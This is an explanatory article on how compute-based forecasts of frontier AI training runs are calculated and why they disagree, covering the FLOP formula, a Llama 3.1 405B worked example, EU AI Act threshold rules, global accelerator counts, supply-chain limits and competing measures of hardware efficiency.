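# Why compute-based forecasts of frontier AI training runs disagree

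## How the size of a training run is calculated

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. Chips pass text or other data through the network, compare its predictions with the real data, and adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, hundreds of billions of them in a large language model) to make the predictions slightly better. They repeat this for weeks or months. Analysts measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulating AI by compute, uses the term in the same sense. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Analysts write these very large totals in shorthand, where 1e25 FLOP means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

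Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. It attributes most of this growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. Forecasters want to know whether the growth can continue and how large the largest run will be if it does.

Some forecasters estimate the size of future training runs to inform AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI systems will reach given levels of ability. Larger runs have so far tended to produce more capable models, so the size of a future run roughly indicates what the model will be able to do. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took around 2e21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 took around 2e25, a factor of 10,000 more. Epoch AI (2024), in its analysis of whether scaling can continue to 2030, uses another factor of 10,000 as the benchmark for the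 decade. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) gives his own estimate as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

The other use is legal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). As training runs grow, more models exceed this fixed threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 1e25 FLOP in April 2025, and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, it forecasts a rise from 2 models to between 45 and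 148. In a similar projection from its own database, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Such counts depend on a forecast of the largest run. Kumar and Manning define every other model's size relative to the largest model of its year, so an error in the forecast of the largest affects all the others. For their growth rate in AI compute, they also gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical trend. An agency that uses their numbers to plan its staffing therefore relies indirectly on Dean's assumptions about chip factories.

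### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast a chip performs it, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading widely used AI chip of 2024, has a theoretical maximum speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 317 years to perform 1e25 FLOP.

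Writers don't spell "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" consistently, so a reader has to check each time whether the term means a total number of floating-point operations or the number per second. Meta's engineers write "FLOPs" for a total. NVIDIA uses "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second in the instructions for one of its benchmarks.

Companies train on many kinds of chip, including Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainiums, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia's later B200, at about 2.5e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, counts as 2.5 H100e. Dean converts chips by their total processing performance, which is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), and he leaves out chips that score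 less than roughly a quarter of that. The H100e measures only arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth also matters a good deal for running a finished model, and Dean uses a bandwidth-based unit when he discusses that.

### The formula

With these units, the size of a run is a product of four quantities:

C = N × P × U × T

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips that work on the run.
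- P is the peak throughput of one chip, the FLOP/s it could reach on paper at the precision (bits per number) that the run uses.
- U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the chips turn into operations the model requires.
- T is the time the chips spend on the run, in seconds.

Utilisation is typically 30–50% for large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to sizing past runs. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

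If N is in H100e, then P has to be the speed of an H100, even when the actual chips are newer. Multiplying a count of H100-equivalents by the speed of a B200 counts the B200's improvement over the H100 twice. This mistake is easy to make because neither number looks wrong by itself.

For a run that has already happened, N is a fact about a building somewhere, and the developer may even have published it. For a run in 2028 nobody knows it. Forecasters can build it up from larger quantities:

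N = world fleet × lab share × run share

The world fleet is all the AI chips installed and operating on a given date, measured in H100e. The lab share is the fraction of the fleet available to one developer, whether owned or rented. The run share is the fraction of that developer's compute that goes to a single run while the run lasts. Dean, for example, multiplies 38 million H100e by 14% and then by 36%, which leaves about 1.9 million H100e for the run he expects to end in early 2027.

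The full formula now has six factors on the right-hand side. If any one of them is off by a factor of two, so is the result. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If all six inputs are 30% too high, the result is almost five times the correct value.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, starts from money in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He multiplies what a company could spend on a training system by the FLOP/s a dollar will buy, and uses the product in place of N × P. Utilisation and time enter as before. A commenter on the post compared this with a supply-side version, which multiplies chip performance per unit of area by the area of chips the world produces, the share one run gets, and the run's length. As written, that version omits utilisation, so it gives what the chips could do rather than what they did. The commenter worried that the price of a chip includes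 the designer's profit margin, so if margins collapse, a dollar buys more computing power even if chips have not improved. Nesov replied that even a very large cut in margins would shorten the later slowdown, which he expects to last more than twenty years, by only about three years.

In principle, estimates based on spending and estimates based on chip production must agree, because someone has to make and pay for every chip. In a forecast they can differ, because an analyst who starts from spending may assume more chips than manufacturers will produce, and one who starts from production may assume more demand than there will be.

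The same formula applies to past and future runs, though how much the analyst knows about each term differs. Analysts can also start with the compute and solve for one of the other quantities. In an appendix to its 2030 analysis, Epoch AI calculates how many chips a hypothetical run would need by dividing the run's compute by its length and by the effective speed of a chip. It warns that the answer is too low because utilisation gets worse as clusters grow.

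### A past run: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published most of what the formula needs. Epoch AI gives the run 16,000 H100s and 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At 1e15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation,

C = 16,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 6.2e6 ≈ 4e25 FLOP.

The 40% is close to what Meta measured. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports between 38% and 43% across three cluster configurations.

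A second method ignores the hardware altogether. For every token of training data (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the network makes its prediction, and the other four when the training algorithm works out how the parameters should change. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

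C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP,

which is also the figure that Meta states. The two methods agree to within about 5%.

This is a weaker confirmation than it looks, because utilisation here is the number of operations the model requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak, and engineers calculate the first number from the model's architecture, much as the second method does. With Meta's measured utilisation in the formula, the comparison mostly tests whether the chip count and the number of days are right.

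Two other published numbers can be used to check those figures. Meta's model card, copied on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, but sixteen thousand chips would use only 27.6 million in 72 days. The extra hours may come from restarts, later stages of training, or both; Meta's log of interruptions has 148 entries for faulty GPUs alone. NVIDIA counts 2.17e16 operations for one 8,192-token training sequence of this model, about 9% more than the rule of six gives. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the network compares tokens with one another, because the rule leaves it out.

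| Method | Inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| Chips and days | 16,000 H100s, 72 days, 40% of 1e15 FLOP/s | 4.0e25 FLOP |
| NVIDIA's count per sequence | 2.17e16 FLOP per 8,192 tokens, 15.6e12 tokens | 4.1e25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million hours at Meta's measured 4e14 FLOP/s | 4.4e25 FLOP |

The highest estimate for this run is about 17% above the lowest. The developer was unusually open, so outsiders probably can't estimate other runs much more precisely than this, but it is precise enough to compare forecasts that differ by factors of five or ten.

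The rule of six applies to fewer models than the hardware formula does. It suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so an analyst who plugs in the total will get a number that is far too high. Parameter and token counts aren't available for future models, so forecasters use the hardware formula to estimate the size of a run and the rule of six mainly to check whether enough data exists to train the model.

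### The European Commission's version

Both methods have official standing in the EU. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which came out on 18 July 2025, contains instructions for developers who need to know whether they have crossed a threshold. For what it calls the hardware-based approach, the European Commission (2025) gives

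C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of GPUs or other hardware units, L the total duration of use in seconds, H their peak theoretical performance in FLOP/s, and U the average percentage of utilisation over that time. This is the formula above with other letters. (The Commission keeps P for parameters, in its version of the rule of six, C ≈ 6 · P · D.)

Under the guidelines, a developer using several types of chip averages their peak performances, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. An exact calculation for Llama 3.1 would require this, since Meta reports set-ups with 8,192 and with 16,384 chips. All operations count equally, whatever their precision. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so an hour of 8-bit work can add twice as much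 to the legal total.

One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates a total of 6.5e23 FLOP. The 50% seems high, since it is at the top of Epoch AI's typical range and above anything Meta reported for its own run. At 40%, the total would be about 5.3e23 FLOP.

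The Commission tolerates an error of that size. It accepts any method as long as the developer's best judgement puts the estimate within 30% of the true figure, and it asks developers to write down their assumptions. The tolerance only matters for models close to a threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B would be over the 1e25 line by a factor of about four on any of the estimates in the table. For models that are close, the hard part may be deciding which computation to count. The Commission includes, for instance, the generation of private synthetic training data, even the samples that the developer throws away. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the same two methods and a need for standardised ones.

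### Three forecasts

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a run of 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. In April 2025, Dean expected the largest runs to reach about 2e28 FLOP by early 2027. Also in 2025, Nesov calculated that a training system built in 2028 could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP.

The estimates from Epoch AI, Dean, and Nesov are different kinds of claim. Epoch AI looked at four possible limits (electric power, chip production, data, and communication delays between chips) and worked out how large a run each would permit. It left open whether anyone will pay for such a run. Dean describes what he thinks a leading company will do in a scenario where AI progress is very fast. Nesov's number applies only if somebody spends $140 billion on one training system, which he calls "borderline plausible".

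The forecasts are also for different dates, so comparing their headline figures directly is misleading. Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 FLOP is the largest, but its forecast is the lowest of the three when they are compared at the same date. It extends the historical trend, starting from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and multiplying training compute by 4.1 each year for six years. This gives roughly 1.5e27 FLOP in early 2027, and Dean's figure for that date is more than ten times as large. For the second half of 2028 it gives between 1e28 and 2e28 FLOP, and Nesov's figure is between two and five times as large.

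Much of that gap comes from different starting points. Dean and Nesov both think the largest runs of 2024 took about 3e26 FLOP, eight times as much as Llama 3.1. Growth of 4.1 times a year from there would come within a factor of about two of Dean's 2e28 by early 2027 and pass Nesov's 5e28 before the end of 2028.

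## How many accelerators there are

A forecast based on chip supply starts with the size of the world fleet. Nobody publishes that number. Analysts infer it from chips made or chips sold, which leave traces in company accounts, and their totals differ by millions of H100e depending on which of these they count:

- Chips made in a year are the ones that manufacturers finish, whether or not anyone buys them.
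- Chips sold to date are the running total of sales.
- Chips installed and running have a place in a data centre, with power and cooling. This is the world fleet.
- Chips still worth using are the ones left after failures and after owners retire old models.

Supply forecasts estimate the number of chips made, and the best public data cover the number sold, but the formula for a training run's compute uses the number running.

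### Made, sold and running

Manufacturers finish the parts of a chip weeks before anyone records a sale. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a dataset on chip components, puts the gap at about ten weeks for the silicon and eight weeks for packaging and memory. Some finished chips stay unsold for much longer. In April 2025, US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a slower chip it had designed for China. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so counting chips made instead of chips sold adds about 0.7 million H100e for the H200s. It adds only about 0.1 million for the H20s, at roughly 0.15 H100e each.

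The main public source for sales is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that infers them from company revenue, prices and media reports. It is meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, even if they are not yet online. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and converts all chip counts to H100e by peak speed at 8 bits. Dean's conversion uses total processing performance instead, but the results rarely differ much, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

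Counting chips would be misleading. In the January 2026 version of its data, Epoch AI lists about 1.07 million Nvidia AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later. Their combined computing power rose from 0.83 million to 2.4 million H100e, because Nvidia had moved to the B200 and B300, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and contain about twice as much silicon.

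By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running at that date, the number sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running.

A short delay removes so many chips because the stock is growing so fast. About a fifth of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last three months of 2025. As a rule of thumb, if the stock grows by a factor g each year, then

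running = sold ÷ g^(delay in years).

With g = 3, this gives about 15 million for a one-quarter delay and 11.5 million for a two-quarter delay, close to Epoch AI's figures. If the stock grew by only 25% a year, a two-quarter delay would reduce it by about a tenth.

It isn't clear how long chips take to start running after Nvidia records their sale. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months from the chips' arrival, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. Nvidia may record the sale before the chips arrive, for example when it sells to a company that builds servers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's recorded sales and the date when OpenAI can use the chips. One quarter therefore seems a reasonable central value for the delay, and two quarters is possible. The delay affects the growth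 rate of the running fleet only if it changes. If it fell from two quarters to one over a year, the fleet would grow by an extra third that year without any increase in production.

Retired chips currently make little difference to the count. Epoch AI does not subtract old chips from its totals, because most of the computing power is new. When the stock triples every year, chips more than two years old make up a ninth of it, and those more than three years old about 4%. If growth fell to 25% a year, about 40% of the stock would be more than four years old, and a forecaster would have to decide how long owners keep chips running. Epoch AI says the exact lifetime is controversial.

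The sales figures are uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two, and some revisions have been large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% because it changed its assumptions about which models Google was buying. The world total should be more reliable than these examples suggest, since the Trainium2 cut removed only about 0.7 million H100e and errors for different companies partly cancel. Errors in the sales data probably affect the total less than the choice between counting chips sold and chips running, which can change it by a factor of 1.7.

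### From wafers to chips

To forecast future supply, analysts look at the three main inputs to an AI chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity, prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts them into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the dies quickly. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory on a common base, and nearly all leading AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. Each input allows a certain number of chips:

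- wafers × chips' worth of dies per wafer × the fraction of dies that work × the fraction that survive packaging
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer × the fraction that survive packaging
- memory supply ÷ memory per chip × the fraction that survive packaging

The smallest of the three sets the limit. Epoch AI's component model runs the same calculation backwards. It starts with the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD produced, calculates how much of each input those chips required, and divides each amount by the world supply of that input.

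In 2025 the four companies used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 10% of its advanced wafer capacity (about 12% in a shorter summary by Epoch AI). Packaging and memory, not wafers, therefore limited production.

The tightest input changed from packaging to memory within the year. The four companies took 98–99% of packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25, but their share fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC expanded quickly. Memory became scarcer. Nvidia's B300 is 2.5 times as fast as its H100 but uses 3.6 times as much HBM (288 GB, up from 80 GB). In a breakdown of component costs, Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the four companies' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. An analyst who forecasts H100e from packaging alone would miss this shift.

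Dean built his forecast from these inputs in April 2025. TSMC had announced that it would expand packaging by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected similar growth in demand. Both kinds of capacity had just grown 2.5-fold in a year, so Dean expected the companies to beat their plans and assumed 2x a year for each. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to make. Packaging lines lose more of them or need refitting, and the memory stacks grow from 8 layers to 12 and 16. This left 1.65x a year for the amount of chip produced, measured in H100-sized pieces of silicon. Multiplying by 1.35x for the yearly improvement in what a piece of silicon can do gives the growth in computing power:

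2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.65, and 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.25 a year.

At this rate the world's stock rises from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 100 million at the end of 2027. The factors describe growth in annual production, but Dean multiplies them together and applies the result to the stock. The stock grows at the same rate as production only after several years of steady growth.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030 identified the same two constraints but used a much wider range for annual growth in GPU output, from 30% to 100%. Dean's 65% is close to the middle. After allowing for several developers sharing the supply and for chips that serve finished models to users, Epoch AI estimated that 100 million H100e could go to one training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about growth, since after six years output would be 13 times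 as high at 100% annual growth as at 30%.

### The forecasts against the outcome

Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. This is mainly a count of chips made, because the entries in that row of his table, "cumulative H100e available", are close to the sum of each year's production. His forecast is 10% below Epoch AI's count of chips sold. It is 12% above the number running if installation takes one quarter, and 50% above if installation takes two.

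This was a good forecast of the total stock because Dean's high starting point nearly offset his low growth rate. Epoch AI found that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Dean had started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to roughly double.

| | End of 2024 | Added in 2025 | End of 2025 | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 8.5M H100e | 11M | 18M | 2.1x |
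| Epoch AI's count of chips sold | about 6.7M | about 13M | about 20M | 3x |

The extra growth seems to have come more from production than from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the share of advanced wafers going to the four large designers rose from about 7% in 2024 to 10% in 2025, while TSMC's output of such wafers rose by about half. The designers therefore used a little over twice as much silicon as the year before, which is faster growth than Dean's 1.65x and at or slightly above the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range. Average packaging capacity also doubled, as Dean had assumed before his deduction for difficulty. Without the deduction, his method gives 2 × 1.35 = 2.7x, and Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was added in 2025 as in 2024. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that manufacturing difficulties limited growth less than he expected, and packaging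 yields for Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) did improve during 2025.

The industry's packaging figures for 2026 look closer to Dean's reduced rate. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 90,000 to 110,000 a year later. Average capacity in 2026 would then be about 1.6x the 2025 average. Output could grow faster than that for a while, because the four large designers were using only 84% of the capacity at the end of 2025.

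The sales data for 2026 show fast growth, though probably slower than in 2025. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed growth of 2.6x in a year for computing capacity. Epoch AI's earlier trend of 3.3x a year starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023, so 2.5x is the better guide for forecasts from 2026 onwards.

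Shipments in a single quarter can differ greatly from the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. That total is about half the combined sales of all the large designers in the third quarter of 2025.

If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total sold by the end of the year will be about 53 million H100e, compared with 40 million in Dean's table. If installation takes one quarter, about 42 million would be running. Dean's figures therefore still work fairly well as forecasts of the running fleet, although he did not derive them that way. Someone who trusts his production figures for 2027 would need to correct them for installation time. In his table, 60 million of the 100 million H100e are made that year, so a one-quarter delay would leave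 at most about 85 million running at the end of it.

### What could slow growth later

Dean expects wafers to become the limit after 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, and he calculates that even if AI chip production doubled every year, the share would stay below about 40% in 2027. Four doublings of 3% actually give 48% before counting new capacity, but that still leaves room for growth. After 2027, he expects growth in chip production to fall from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. With chips still improving by 1.35x a year, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.7x annually.

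The shift may come later than Dean thinks. TSMC's advanced lines also make processors for phones and personal computers, and Apple alone probably uses more of the newest wafers than the four large AI chip designers together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* points out that AI companies can outbid these customers, which makes wafers a less strict limit than packaging or memory. If AI's use of advanced wafers grows 1.65x a year and TSMC's capacity 1.15x, as Dean assumes, AI chips' share would rise from 11% in 2025 to nearly half by 2029. If AI's use kept doubling each year, the share would pass half in 2028. TSMC's capacity may also grow faster than 15% a year, since its output rose by much more than that in 2025, although some of the increase could have come from restarting idle lines.

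The Europe 2031 scenario's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which builds on Dean's work, places the limit one step further back in the supply chain, at the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits on wafers. It assumes growth will fall from about 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031. As a check, it estimates that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by then. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2031. The scenario expects a world total of about 370 gigawatts in 2031, which is close to that limit. These figures measure electric power. The number of H100e would grow faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt.

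In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to bind. It assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow about 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI, ten times the amount at the end of 2023. Epoch AI described this estimate as conservative, and construction has since moved much faster. The Europe 2031 scenario puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. If around 70% of that is in the United States, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of where AI chips have gone since 2022, American AI data centres had already reached two-thirds of the capacity projected for 2030.

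This doesn't rule out a power shortage. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e in 2025, including everything else in the data centre, but OpenAI's disclosed capacity implies about 1,100 watts per H100e. A shortage would also be hard to see in the sales data at first, because buyers would continue to take delivery. Chips would wait longer for a connection, and the gap between the number sold and the number running would widen before sales fell.

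Construction times are the basis of a more general argument for a slowdown. In an article on the time between planning a project and using the result, Epoch AI estimates how this time increases with the size of the investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
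| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to construction time. The article argues that investors facing uncertain returns will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but will pay for one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. As each step takes longer, growth slows. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its computing resources kept growing at 2.2x a year, but longer construction times would delay this to about 2035. The argument is about one developer's total computing resources, so it applies to the world fleet only if the other large buyers behave the same way.

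The article also gives reasons for doubt. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Governments could pay for faster construction, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. The evidence so far supports these doubts. Since Colossus opened in 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and by late 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about 3x a year. But both figures describe projects that companies could start before they needed new chip factories, which have the longest construction times in the table.

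## Chip speed and the meanings of hardware efficiency

Once a forecaster has a number of chips, they need the peak throughput of each one. NVIDIA publishes peaks of 4e15, 17.5e15, 35e15 and 50e15 FLOP/s for its new Rubin chip. These differ in how many bits represent each number and in whether the chip may skip zeros. A forecaster who picks the wrong peak can overstate a training run's compute by more than a factor of ten.

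A forecast for later years also needs a rate of chip improvement. Analysts use "hardware efficiency" for four different ratios, which are easy to confuse because most of them improve by between 1.25x and 1.5x a year.

### Where the peak comes from

A chip's peak is the number of its arithmetic units, times the operations each unit completes per clock cycle, times the cycles per second. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and Nvidia's chips have special units for this, the tensor cores. The H100 has 528 of them, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, and runs at about 1.85 billion cycles per second. With 16-bit numbers, each core completes roughly 1,000 operations per cycle, so

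528 × 1,000 × 1.85e9 ≈ 1e15 FLOP/s.

Designers can raise any of the three factors. Compared with the A100, its predecessor, the H100 has 1.22 times as many tensor cores, each core does twice as much per cycle, and the clock is 1.31 times as fast. Together, these make the H100's peak speed 3.2 times the A100's, which agrees with the speeds in a specification table on Wccftech. A chip reaches its peak speed only if every core works on every cycle, which no real run achieves.

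A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it multiplies. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and an 8-bit number only 256. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on the chip, and the chip has less data to move for each number. An H100 can do about 0.99e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.98e15 with 8-bit numbers.

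The move away from 32-bit numbers brought an even larger gain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the average AI chip is about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Speed at 32 bits doubled every 2.3 years, so the change equaled about seven years of normal progress. Part of the gain came from the tensor cores rather than the shorter numbers. Developers can get a gain like this only once, and there aren't many bits left to remove.

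Nvidia's speed figures also depend on whether they assume sparsity. Its tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which doubles the H100's speed on paper. Engineers can sometimes prune a finished model to fit this pattern, but during training the parameters keep changing and few are exactly zero, so developers rarely use the feature. For a training run, the right peak speed is the "dense" figure, which assumes no skipping.

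Sparse figures are easy to mistake for dense ones. The table on Wccftech lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which is the sparse figure and twice the dense one. Even a reader who knows the chip may not notice the problem, because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's dense 8-bit speed. Halving a sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. Half of Rubin's sparse 4-bit figure for running finished models, 50e15 FLOP/s, is 25e15, but NVIDIA lists the chip's dense 4-bit speed for training as 35e15.

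### The precision of recent training runs

Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which can spoil a training run. Developers therefore often keep the sensitive calculations at 16 bits or more and use 8 bits for the rest. According to NVIDIA, the H100's software and hardware can together choose between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations in each layer of the network.

A training run that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit operations speeds up less than the chip's specifications suggest. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If 80% of a run's operations use 8-bit numbers and the rest use 16-bit numbers, the run takes 0.8 ÷ 2 + 0.2 = 0.6 of the time it would take with 16-bit numbers throughout, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

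Developers have disclosed training runs at different numerical precisions. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, while the start-up Inflection AI used 8-bit numbers for Inflection-2, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the electricity industry, gives two more examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek mixed 8-bit and 16-bit numbers for DeepSeek-V3, and Nvidia has trained a model of its own in an 8-bit format. In August 2025, EPRI said that most recent models were trained with 16-bit numbers and that it expected developers to switch to 8 bits soon.

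Epoch AI had also expected the switch to 8-bit training, partly because a co-founder of Anthropic suggested that it would become standard at the leading companies. EPRI was more cautious about the benefit, warning that efficiency may not double in practice because models could learn less well with 8-bit numbers or utilisation could fall.

### Four ratios with one name

Hardware efficiency can mean FLOP/s per chip, per unit of chip area, per watt or per dollar. A forecaster who starts from a number of chips needs FLOP/s per chip, one who starts from wafers or packaging capacity needs FLOP/s per unit of area, one who starts from electricity supply needs FLOP/s per watt, and one who starts from investment needs FLOP/s per dollar.

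The ratios can differ a lot even for the same two chips. The GB200 is the version of Nvidia's B200 that comes in complete racks. Epoch AI counts it as 2.53 H100e and estimates that it draws 2,090 watts, including its share of the power for servers and networking, against 1,453 watts for an H100. Epoch AI puts the GB200's performance per dollar at 1.76 times the H100's.

| Measure | Gain from H100 to GB200 |
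|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip | 2.5x |
| FLOP/s per watt | about 1.75x |
| FLOP/s per dollar | about 1.75x |
| FLOP/s per unit of chip area | about 1.25x |

The gain per chip is the largest because Nvidia put about twice as much silicon into each chip. A bigger chip costs more, draws more power and takes up more of a wafer, so only part of the extra speed improves the other three ratios.

Over longer periods, the rates that forecasters use are closer together. For speed per chip, Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured growth of 36% a year at 16 bits. The others come from the three forecasts this comparison follows:

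| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over six years | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per watt | 1.28x | 4.4x | Epoch AI, for power in 2030 |
| FLOP/s per unit of area | 1.35x | 6x | Dean, for chip production |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.36x | 6.3x | Rahman, as a historical trend |
| FLOP/s per dollar | about 1.4x | 7.5x | Nesov, for what a budget buys |

The gap between 1.28x and 1.4x a year is small, but it compounds. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much computing power a one-gigawatt data centre will hold in six years. The right rate for this question is the rate per watt, which gives 4.4 times as much as today. The rate per dollar gives 7.5 times as much, which is too high by a factor of 1.7.

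An analyst who has picked the right ratio must still choose between trends. For efficiency per watt, Epoch AI's 2023 study found a doubling every 3 years at 32 bits, or 1.26x a year, in a broad set of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave 1.4x for leading chips at 16 bits. Over six years, these rates compound to 4x and 7.5x, a gap as large as the one between the per-watt and per-dollar ratios in the table. EPRI considers the slower rate statistically firmer, because the faster one comes from only nine chips, but thinks those nine may better represent what AI companies buy. It uses the average, 1.33x. The B200 supports the slower rate. Based on the chip's power rating alone, it is 62% more efficient than the H100, which EPRI converts to 27% a year.

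Estimates of performance per dollar vary even more. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that it doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 1.39x a year, which is almost the same as Nesov's rate. Epoch AI's newer data give 1.49x a year for 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.36x to 1.66x. Over six years, 1.49x a year would compound to 11x.

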